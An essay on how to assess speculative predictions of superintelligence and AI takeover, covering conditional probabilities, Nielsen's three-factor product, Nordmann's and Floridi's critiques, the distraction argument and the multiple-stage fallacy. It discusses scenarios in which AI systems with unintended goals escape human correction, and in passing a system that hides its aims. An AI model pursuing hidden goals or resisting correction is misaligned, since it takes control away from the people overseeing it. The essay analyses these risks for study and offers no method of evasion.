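# Speculative predictions about superintelligence: why they are hard to assess, and when they justify early research

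## What is predicted, and what the prediction is used for

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every living grandmaster does not qualify, because it cannot draft a contract or plan an experiment. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces the idea of a runaway AI to the computer scientist John von Neumann, who considered it in the mid-1940s but ultimately rejected it. Two decades later Jack Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine repeatedly improves itself. By the late 1980s writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge had extended this into a predicted "technological singularity", and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out how a superintelligent system might take over the world.

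Most of the disputed predictions have the same form. If someone creates superintelligent systems, if their goals differ from what people intended, and if nobody corrects them in time, then humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. How likely that outcome is and whether research on it is worth starting now are separate questions, but people often answer one and assume they have answered the other.

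### Conditional claims, conditional probabilities and credences

A conditional claim has the form "if A, then B". "If the dam breaks, the village floods" can be true even if the dam never breaks, so an engineer who makes this claim is not predicting a flood.

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is how probable B is assuming A is true. A commuter might have a 5% chance of arriving late on an ordinary day and a 60% chance if the train drivers are on strike. The 60% figure doesn't indicate how likely a strike is.

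A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone who would take either side of a three-to-one bet on a friend turning up tonight has a credence of 75% that the friend will come. Another person who knows the same friend may reasonably say 60%.

Paul Christiano has recently given an example of each kind of number. Christiano co-invented a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In lectures that November, published as Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argued that if developers built AI as fast as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50%. The September figures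 are unconditional credences, whereas the November figure is conditional on developers building AI as fast as they can, so repeating it without that condition changes the claim.

An overall probability and a conditional one constrain each other. Someone who puts takeover at 15% overall, and at 50% if there is an all-out race, can give the race a probability of at most 30%, because 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Christiano's own figures can't be combined this way, because his September estimate covers three years and the published summary of his lectures gives no period for the 50% estimate. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) also reports an estimate by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who in December 2024 gave a 10–20% risk that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years. Hinton's estimate concerns a different event over a different period.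 All of these estimates are personal judgements, as Christiano has acknowledged about his own.

### Nielsen's three factors

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen gave the chain of conditions a compact form. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, took three events from an essay that Vinge published in 1993:

- A: within about 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
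- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence, until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: the world changes so much that it becomes unrecognisable. This is the Singularity.

He then wrote the probability of C as a product:

P(C) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) × P(A)

If A happens in 500 of 1,000 possible futures, B in half of those, and C in two fifths of the futures where B happens, then C happens in 100 of the 1,000, or 10%. Multiplying the fractions gives the exact probability of C as long as C cannot happen without B, nor B without A. But people may not be able to estimate the fractions sensibly, and longer chains bring mathematical problems of their own.

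Nielsen did not argue for particular values. He argued for the ranges that a reasonable person might defend, one wide and one moderate.

| Factor | Wide range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.1–0.9 | 0.2–0.8 |
| P(B\|A) | 0.1–0.9 | 0.2–0.8 |
| P(C\|B) | 0.2–0.9 | 0.3–0.8 |
| P(C), the product | 0.002–0.73 | 0.012–0.51 |

The wide range runs from 0.2% to just over 70%, a factor of about 365. Even the moderate range spans a factor of more than 40.

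He defended the limits on the grounds that we know too little to go beyond them. He argued that putting P(A) at 0.01 would take a deep insight into how human thought works that nobody yet has, and that putting it at 0.99 would mean ruling out every unknown obstacle, including a collapse of civilisation in the meantime. He also cited research on overconfidence. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

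From this Nielsen concluded that even the committed sceptic's estimate of one in 500 makes the Singularity a serious possibility. One of his readers objected that the method would give a respectable probability to any teacup in the sky that nobody had looked for. Nielsen answered that we sometimes have good reason to assign a very low probability. A teapot orbiting Saturn would have had to travel on one of very few spacecraft, each with a tight weight limit, so we know enough to call it wildly unlikely. This answers the reader's objection but gives less support to the ranges, because 0.1 is only the point below which Nielsen found it hard to take an estimate seriously.

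Another reader doubted the structure because software minds of only human ability could be copied at will and run at high speed, which might be enough to transform the world without B. If so, the product covers only one route to C, and P(C) is higher than the product.

C also does not imply catastrophe, because a world transformed beyond recognition might be a very good one. Nielsen's 70% is therefore not a probability of doom. The probability of catastrophe by this route, which is the disputed prediction, is the probability of C multiplied by at least one more factor, the probability that things go badly wrong given C. Since no factor exceeds 1, catastrophe by this route cannot be more probable than C.

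A and B both looked remote when Nielsen wrote. By late 2026 they no longer do, though neither is settled. On A, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested in September that people may one day date the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and reason as humans do, to the company's GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives reasons for doubt. The model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of skill at unfamiliar puzzles, with special supporting software, but 62.7% with the neutral version. Newer models followed in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six of them on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI; none met its standard for an employee. On B, the main new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit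 that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though people still do the research and AI mostly assists. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from usage data at OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the best-known forecasts project. A weak form of B, in which AI speeds up AI research under human direction, therefore seems to have begun, but the strong form that Vinge described has not.

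### Four things a prediction may have to support

A prediction can serve as a forecast, or as a reason for a research programme, a costly policy or a halt to development. The same estimate may be good enough for one of these uses and useless for another, as the example of a flood-prone town shows.

Suppose a hydrologist estimates a 1% chance each year that the river will do $100 million of damage. The expected loss is then $1 million a year. Another hydrologist estimates 0.1%, which makes the expected loss $100,000 a year. A survey of the riverbed costs $50,000, a levee $20 million, and moving the whole town $300 million. If the levee stops every flood, it pays for itself in 20 years on the first estimate and 200 years on the second. Moving the town would take 300 or 3,000 years to pay for itself. The survey is worth buying on either estimate if it has a fair chance of leading to a cheap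 way to reduce the losses. So the town can order the survey now, but it needs to settle at least part of the hydrologists' disagreement before deciding on the levee.

In general, a measure is worth its cost if the amount by which it lowers the probability of a loss, multiplied by the size of that loss, exceeds the cost. A forecast gives only the probability before anyone acts. It doesn't include the size of the loss, and estimating how much a given measure would lower the probability requires separate evidence.

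A prediction used only as a forecast just has to be accurate. A credence of 1% or 60% can be an excellent forecast. Support for it comes from a record of similar forecasts that came true about as often as their stated probabilities, or from good reasons for each factor in the product. Nielsen's wide range fails as a forecast because hardly any outcome would count against it.

A prediction needs less support to justify research. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan for alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend) in case today's methods fail completely. The money for such work goes to salaries and some computing, and its funders can stop at any time. Justifying it requires reason to think that the danger is not negligible, that the research might help, and that the same work would help less if done later.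 None of these depends on a precise probability. The third is the main argument for starting early.

A costly policy, such as compulsory safety standards for every developer, burdens people who never accepted the argument for it. For such a policy, it starts to matter roughly how probable the predicted outcome is, just as the hydrologists' disagreement mattered for the levee. Evidence that the policy would work matters too.

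A call for a halt needs the most evidence to justify it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Justifying this requires showing that the danger is large and close enough that waiting would be worse, that a ban would work despite developers who ignore it, and that its benefits outweigh whatever medicine, science and income people would forgo. Specialists' opinions are some evidence about the danger, but much weaker evidence about the rest. A survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development, but that figure combines two demands that would require very different sacrifices. Christiano thinks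 we should probably slow down now, until there is enough security and governance in place to let us slow down later, when it matters more.

This reasoning becomes questionable when applied to extinction. If the loss is vast enough, almost any measure that makes it even slightly less likely seems justified, whatever the sacrifice. Defenders of early research do not need that argument, because the research requires little sacrifice.

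### The two positions

Critics hold that these predictions are too poorly grounded to guide anything. Grba argues that terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" are so vague that they leave room for almost any claim, and that Bostrom describes at length how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how such a program would arise. He also objects that scholars of existential risk favor this danger over calamities for which there is plenty of data, and that their speculation affects research and politics. Bringsjord et al. (2011) distinguish three doctrines about belief in things nobody has seen: that it must rest on deductive argument, that it must rest on direct perception, or that one should believe without evidence. Nobody has perceived a superintelligence, so a critic can fairly demand an argument in which every step holds, and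 say that anyone who cannot produce one is asking for faith.

Defenders reply that the prediction does not depend on a single chain of events. Muehlhauser (2012) compares an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, outcomes that can be reached by several paths, and notes that people tend to underestimate how likely such outcomes are. On this view, not knowing which path AI will take does not count against the prediction. If the details become clear only once the systems exist, people who wait for them will begin their research too late. Christiano's backup plan puts this reasoning into practice.

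Someone can doubt the forecast and still accept the research. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that, given our ignorance, there was relatively little worth saying about the Singularity yet, but he saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to it.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines how optimists and pessimists about AI reach different conclusions. It used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI that guests had voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast, 209 of them on existential risk. The typical argument had five premises, and pessimists used slightly more than optimists, 5.85 against 5.47 on average. Many premises are definitions or present facts, and some support a conclusion by parallel routes, so these figures don't count conditions that must all come true. The method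 also involves guesswork, because the models had to supply at least one unstated premise for about three quarters of the conclusions. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and causes, and rarely over current facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, expects countermeasures to appear as they have after earlier breakthroughs. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, compares it to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues found that both men would regard extinction as unacceptable and that they agree on what today's systems can do. They disagree about how fast more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

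## The philosophical objection to "if and then" speculation

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued that people discussing future technology often turn conditional claims into forecasts. He was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Ethicists were debating whether everyone should have access to the endless life or expanded minds that it might one day provide. Nordmann criticized both sides for treating these as imminent when nobody knew how to achieve them, and he called this practice speculative ethics.

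### Foreshortening the conditional

Nordmann objected to sentences that open with a possible technology and close with a problem that needs immediate attention. In one of his examples, if molecular manufacturing (building objects molecule by molecule) becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganise the economy. The sentence starts with something merely possible and ends with what we need to do today, by which point the "if" has been dropped. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional. In another example, if machines increasingly act on their own, we need to change criminal law so that it holds them responsible.

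His fullest example is immortality. He accepts as true and legitimate the claim that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would face the question whether withholding immortality is tantamount to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can bring about immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder, and everyone else has a duty to support the research, however remote its success. Without offering any evidence about ageing, the speaker has turned a treatment that might be possible into one that research is about to deliver, and has assumed that withholding it would be murder. The speaker also accuses people who merely doubt that a cure is coming, instead of people who keep an existing cure from a dying patient.

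Nordmann's only evidence that anyone argues like this is a remark by Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing. De Grey saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. One can hold that view without accusing doubters of anything, so the example shows how a bad argument would run, but not that people often make it.

It is easy to construct a similar slide for superintelligence. It is reasonable to say that if someone builds a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, and nobody corrects it, humanity may lose control of its future. But before we can say that anyone who won't fund research on this is gambling with human extinction, we must also judge how probable those conditions are and whether the research would help.

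Nordmann contrasts these cases with the claim that if current global warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. This claim has the same grammar, but people used it differently. They did not call for an ethics of life under water, but asked whether there was reason to believe the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them. Both questions concern the past and present, for which there is evidence. The forecast also did not depend on a scientific breakthrough, since it followed from conditions people had already created.

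The test is therefore whether a piece of work investigates the "if" or assumes it. METR's attempt to measure how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic investigates it, while an essay on how citizens should divide the wealth that superintelligent machines will produce assumes it. Alignment research falls between the two. Like climate policy, it concerns whether people can prevent a harm, but superintelligence, unlike warming, depends on capabilities that nobody has yet achieved.

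Climate change also shows the opposite mistake. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022), a study of how planners use pictures of the future, notes that people have failed to treat the effects of climate change as real and approaching. Someone who guards only against believing in futures too readily will miss this kind of error.

### How a possibility comes to look certain

Nordmann's first charge is intellectual sleight of hand. In one of several examples he collected, a newspaper article asked whether it sounded far-fetched that people would routinely use brain implants within 30 years, and answered that this was the most conservative of the scenarios under debate. The prediction gained its credibility from the fact that people were making it, since the writer had not based the answer on what brain scientists thought.

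Extrapolation works in a similar way. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on links between brains and computers, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute in 2002, and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. The minutes added that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Two measurements cannot support that prediction, because they don't show which curve the progress follows. If the speed rises by the same amount every year, it reaches about 173 bits a minute in 2020, or 22 letters. If it rises by the same factor every year, it reaches about 1.4 million bits, or nearly 180,000 letters. Nordmann also doubted the prediction because patients spelled out their letters by intense concentration, and nobody knew how to get from there to reading a thought.

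He also accused Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written in 2006 that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann read this as an inference from "we are not certain" to "both are equally probable", and compared it to creationists' demand for equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof.

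Nordmann's reading of Bostrom is uncharitable. Bostrom gave no probability in the passage, and asking people to consider a possibility is a modest request. But Nordmann has a point that ignorance is weak support for a probability estimate. This criticism also applies to Nielsen's lower limits, which rest on how little we know, and to Nordmann's own description of human-level AI as "incredible". That is a very low estimate, and ignorance supports it no better than a moderate one.

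The charge of sleight of hand shows that a particular argument does not support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. A forecast based on a bad extrapolation can come true by luck or for other reasons. The charge does more damage to a demand for money that rests only on the foreshortened sentence, because once the "if" is restored, the demand has no basis until someone supplies a probability. It does not apply to a funder who states the probability openly and decides to pay anyway. The charge also weakens as the "if" becomes likely, since nobody then needs to hide it. Predictions about superintelligence, however, depend on several ifs. Evidence that very capable systems are coming does not show that their goals will go wrong, and a speaker can defend the first condition carefully while foreshortening the second.

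### Physical and technical possibility

Nordmann found that many of these arguments rest on the assumption that people can build whatever the laws of nature permit. He calls something physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if human beings can build it. A bridge across the Atlantic is physically possible, but no engineer knows how to build one. He quotes the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who made a similar distinction for computers. In Urquhart's view, a machine that wins Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a person, might exist as a mathematical object even if no one could build it.

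The blog post *Against nanoethics*, an account of a meeting with Nordmann, reports that he wanted historians and statisticians to assess Ray Kurzweil's thesis that technology grows exponentially. He also wanted a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility, and scientists to say publicly which of the things that physics allows are also feasible. Nordmann said that, as a citizen, he was "overtaxed" if he had to prepare for everything that does not contradict a few laws of nature.

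Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not that engineers can build it, let alone something far more intelligent. Evidence that they can has to come from engineering. There was little such evidence in 2007. By late 2026 there is a good deal more evidence that engineers can build machines that do much of what people do, but the evidence for superintelligence is still indirect.

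Nordmann does offer one criterion for when a vision of the future deserves scrutiny now, which is that it is used to justify research somebody is currently funding. The prospect of superintelligence meets this criterion today, whether or not it is realistic, because companies are spending heavily on AI that would match and then exceed human abilities. He would still want critics to examine the companies' promises before debating the world those promises describe.

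### The singularity and the Four Horsemen

A year later, in *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) turned to the singularity itself and denied that technological progress was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the arrival of the information age. He argued that productivity charts that rise steeply after 1750 reflect the spread of an economic system that depends on growth, and that economic growth is not the same as technical progress. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, held partly because chip manufacturers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it, and cognitive science has no such plan.

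He also explained why experts don't challenge large claims. In projects that combine several disciplines, each specialist has to trust the others. An engineer who would dispute an extravagant claim about circuits has to accept one about the brain, and everyone involved wants the project to win funding.

The essay weakens one popular argument for the singularity, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is unlikely. As a reader commented beneath it, a history of accelerating technology is supporting evidence but not a necessary condition, because the real question is whether anyone can create an AI that improves itself. Technology in general could slow down while AI continued to advance. Nordmann's comparison also depends on which inventions he counts and how much he thinks each one mattered.

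In 2015 the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi objected more bluntly in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. He granted that we would be in deep trouble if some kind of superintelligence appeared. But we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, and nobody plans for them. He repeated the comparison in a newspaper article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, where he agreed with Stephen Hawking that full AI could end the human race but added that this was equally true of the Horsemen.

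Floridi also distinguished serious possibilities from merely logical ones. "I could be sick tomorrow" deserves attention from someone who already feels unwell. It is also logically possible that a relative you have never heard of has died and left you $10 million, but that is no reason to start spending the money. He considered superintelligence a merely logical possibility because, in his view, nobody had any idea how to begin engineering real AI. He answered appeals to exponential growth with a joke from The Economist, which calculated from the increase in farmed turkeys' size since 1929 that they would be as big as humans in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000.

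The Horsemen comparison works only if we have no more reason to expect superintelligence than to expect the Horsemen. Whether a conditional is worth taking seriously depends on how likely its first half is. "If the brakes fail on this hill, the lorry will crash" is idle speculation when a mechanic has just checked the brakes, but it becomes urgent if the driver smells burning. Floridi argued in 2015 that superintelligence was improbable, but much of his argument concerned whether computers understand or are conscious, and the predicted danger does not depend on that. He also insisted that machines without understanding were outperforming people at more and more tasks, and superintelligence requires only that this trend go much further. His objection weakens as superintelligence becomes more likely, and developments since 2015 have weakened it considerably, even if they have not shown that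 superintelligence is near.

### Questions that may have no intelligible answer

Nordmann's third objection would hold even if the technology arrived tomorrow. He argues that we cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are, so we have no standpoint from which to judge whether a transformed humanity would be better. For example, he thinks no one is in a position to tell whether the world would improve if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. By contrast, a person who wishes to play the piano like Glenn Gould knows what that would involve, because practice and education already lead in that direction. People make sense of "enhancing" whole human beings by replacing them with a list of adjustable traits, such as longer life, sharper senses and less sleep, which they can discuss one by one but which no longer describes anyone's life.

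The objection applies to some predictions about superintelligence more than others. Nielsen's third event, in which the world changes until it is unrecognisable, is open to it, and so are debates about whether people would flourish in such a world. Forecasts of extinction are not, because we understand what it would mean for everyone to die and can judge it by the values we have now. Permanent loss of control is more like extinction in this respect than like Nielsen's third event, although people would need to agree on how much influence over their future counts as control. The objection does count against spending much on describing life among superintelligent machines, however likely those machines become.

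Nordmann objects to presenting thought experiments as foresight. He accepts that philosophers can use impossible cases to think. Descartes, for example, imagined a demon who deceives us about everything we perceive, and learned something from it without believing in the demon.

Urueña builds on this by distinguishing four ways of working with a picture of the future:

- A predictive exercise treats it as what will probably happen.
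- A strategic exercise fixes it as a goal to reach or avoid, and works backwards to the present.
- An exploratory exercise sets several pictures side by side to widen the range of options.
- A critical exercise asks who drew the picture, on what assumptions and in whose interest.

Urueña then considers three of Nordmann's criticisms, from 2007 and from later work: that people come to treat an imagined future as settled, that they stop noticing what is happening around them, and that they overestimate their control over events. All three apply strongly to predictive exercises. Strategic exercises are vulnerable because someone has to fix the goal in advance. The criticisms apply less to exploratory exercises and hardly at all to critical ones. Nordmann recommends a version of the critical kind, so Urueña concludes that his objections are best read as guidance for improving anticipatory work,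 not as reasons to stop it. The comparison is theoretical, and Urueña accepts that how well an exercise avoids these faults depends on how people run it.

Early research on AI can use scenarios in the exploratory way. A team can study how to detect a system that hides its aims without believing that such a system is coming, though it must think the question is worth its time. Urueña also observes that people can treat a future as settled even when they have good reason to expect it. This criticism still applies once superintelligence becomes likely, because researchers who have prepared for one route to catastrophe may overlook another.

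### Ethical attention as a scarce resource

Nordmann's remaining objection is that ethical concern is a scarce resource, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less for developments already under way. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) developed this objection into a plea for less speculation. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology lagged behind the science. By 2009 the field had a dedicated journal and more than a hundred papers and reports, but Nordmann and Arie Rip, who studies science policy, thought most of this work was too futuristic. Ethicists worried about the privacy of thoughts that brain implants might one day read, and mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter moods and even personalities.

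Nordmann and Rip also argued that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate because a philosopher who discusses a technology's dangers makes its promised power more credible. They recommended that ethicists examine the quality of promises about a technology before discussing the consequences, and study particular technologies, such as antibacterial surfaces or smaller semiconductors, instead of "nanotechnology" in general.

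The editors of a 2007 book on nanoethics defended speculation by arguing that even if advanced nanotechnology was a remote possibility, its scenarios were disruptive enough to merit consideration, and that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores what else the same people could have done with their time. They cited the philosopher Rebecca Roache among those who favoured early reflection. She had argued in 2008 that a sufficiently severe outcome can deserve preparation even when it is highly unlikely, and that the complaint about speculation is therefore irrelevant. In her view, effort should go where it protects or produces the most value, and a rule against speculative scenarios would exclude some of the most important work in ethics.

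Roache's reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that improbability alone disqualifies a topic. It is less effective against the argument from opportunity cost, because both sides then agree that effort should go where it does the most good but disagree about where that is, and neither has measured it. Nordmann and Rip's two examples of neglected issues show that some ethicists chose badly, but not that speculation is generally a poor use of time. Roache's reasoning applies especially strongly to superintelligence because it could cause extinction, which is as severe as an outcome can be, but a project that addresses a severe danger may still do nothing to reduce it.

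A prediction can be true even if preparing for it now would be a waste. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, and nobody thinks this forecast is false because it would be foolish to budget for it now. Waste is a good objection to a spending decision if the money would do more good elsewhere. Once the "if" becomes likely, critics can no longer say that people are wasting effort on an implausible future, but people still have to compare that use of effort with others.

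### Do warnings about the future crowd out present harms?

Floridi called the belief in a coming superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting", a preoccupation of rich societies that forget famine, poverty and environmental disaster. More recent critics make the narrower claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion tactic. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants people to concentrate on misinformation, biased training data and the erosion of privacy.

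*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) breaks this distraction argument into premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not yet exist. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

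For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. On legislation, California's governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald that found that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, and funding for organisations in the field had held steady or grown. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but concede there may be some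 trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing about existential risk.

Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so he is not a neutral party. The paper's evidence suggests that attention to present harms did not fall, but the critics claim that these harms received less attention than they otherwise would have. Interest in nearly everything about AI rose after ChatGPT, so present harms could have gained attention in absolute terms and still received less than they would have without the talk of extinction. Detecting that would require comparing similar people, or similar legislatures, of which only some had heard the warnings. But the critics are the ones asserting a causal effect, and the sources that Swoboda and colleagues examined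 do not establish one.

The answer may also depend on who spends time on superintelligence. A parliament has a fixed number of sitting days, so a long debate on superintelligence can displace one on automated benefit decisions. A mathematician who works on alignment, however, might not otherwise have worked on biased hiring software. The distraction argument is therefore a more plausible objection to a campaign for new laws than to a small research programme.

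## What probability theory says about long chains of conditions

Nordmann and Floridi objected to how people reason from an "if". Other critics focus on how many conditions a prediction depends on. They argue that a catastrophe that requires six or ten things to happen is improbable even when each of those things is likely. The arithmetic is sound, but people can misuse it to make an outcome look too unlikely or too likely.

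### The chain rule

P(B|A) is the share of the futures containing A that also contain B, so P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

To add a third condition, treat "A and B" as a single event and repeat the step:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Repeating the same step for any number of conditions gives the chain rule. Nielsen's product is a special case in which the last factor shortens to P(C|B) because B cannot happen without A. The rule holds whether or not the events influence one another, provided each factor is the probability of an event given all the earlier ones.

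No factor exceeds 1, so adding a condition can never raise the probability of the whole chain. Ten conditions at 80% each come to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% each they come to 35%, and for the whole chain to have a 50% chance, they must average about 93%. The core of the critics' case is sound, because anyone who says that catastrophe is likely and requires ten separate things must defend a very high probability for nearly all of them. It is easy to forget that adding conditions can't make a story more probable, since people in experiments often rate a detailed story as more probable than a simpler version of it.

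The number of steps in a prediction depends partly on how finely it is described. Getting to work on time requires waking up, finding the keys, catching the train and several other things, yet most people manage it on most days. If a step with a probability of 80% is split into two equally likely steps, each must have a probability of about 89%. Giving each one 80% instead lowers the total to 64% without any new evidence.

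### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The reference article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 2%.

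By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. If he had a 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two, his overall chance would have been 25%, but his chance on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, was 74%. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the case to illustrate how people make an event look improbable by splitting it into many steps and multiplying badly judged probabilities. Yudkowsky described three errors.

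One mistake is failing to condition on the earlier steps. A Trump who has won the early primaries is a stronger candidate than the Trump of August 2015, so he is more likely to collect the remaining delegates. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the August candidate when estimating the later stages. He added that people find it hard to condition on earlier steps even when they know they should, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than experiencing it does.

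Another error is ignoring other routes to the outcome. The chain rule gives the probability that every condition on the list is met. If the outcome can also happen when one of them is not met, its probability is higher than the product. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case, but it matters for Nielsen's product, which omits the route through fast copies of human-level minds.

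People also tend to give every step a middling probability. In March, the market price implied about 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention. Few people would have given such high numbers beforehand, particularly if they had read that predictions made with 90% confidence often come true less than 90% of the time. But someone who never gives a step more than 80% can push the estimated probability of any event towards zero by adding steps, and a sceptic who wants a low estimate has a motive to add them.

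Silver's forecast is weaker evidence of the fallacy than it looks. Events with a 2% probability do sometimes happen, and he may have been right to start low. Replacing his last two stages with the market's 74% raises the total only from 1.6% to 4.6%, so if the right answer was much higher, most of the error was in the first four stages. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver later called the figures "subjective odds" and admitted that they had not come from a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, instead attributed the error to Silver going beyond the polls, which had pointed to Trump for a long time. If Wang is right, Silver could have made the same mistake without multiplying probabilities. Silver later suggested that he should have started from 10–12%, but Wang doubted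 that he would have revised the number if Trump had lost.

### Kaufman's defence of the method

Yudkowsky advised people never to reason in this way. The example he considered worst was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered him point by point. Every probability in his estimate was already conditional on the earlier steps going well, as a footnote had explained. He had considered other routes, such as reviving the body instead of scanning the brain, but gave that one less than 0.1%. He also was not looking for a low answer, since he wanted cryonics to work and, before building the model, had set the probability at which he would sign up.

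Kaufman conceded that his first version contained so many categories of "other" failure that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for unnamed reasons, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprises and then judge the next step as if they had really happened. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example using Kaufman's numbers, which implied roughly a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, in which case somebody would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to trace effects like this through about 30 estimates.

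Kaufman defended the method by pointing out that businesses routinely predict sales by multiplying the rates at which customers pass from one step to the next, and that this works much better than guessing the total. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters split questions up this way all the time. The comparison with sales is limited, though, because a shop can measure its conditional rates, such as the share of people who fill a basket that go on to pay, and there is no way to count how often people fail to correct a superintelligent system with the wrong goals.

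The chain formula is as valid for 30 steps as for three. Anyone with a view about the overall probability is committed to some combination of values for the steps, and leaving those values unstated doesn't make them more accurate. The "multiple-stage fallacy" objection therefore works only if the critic can say which factor is too low or which route is missing.

### Two worldviews and six steps

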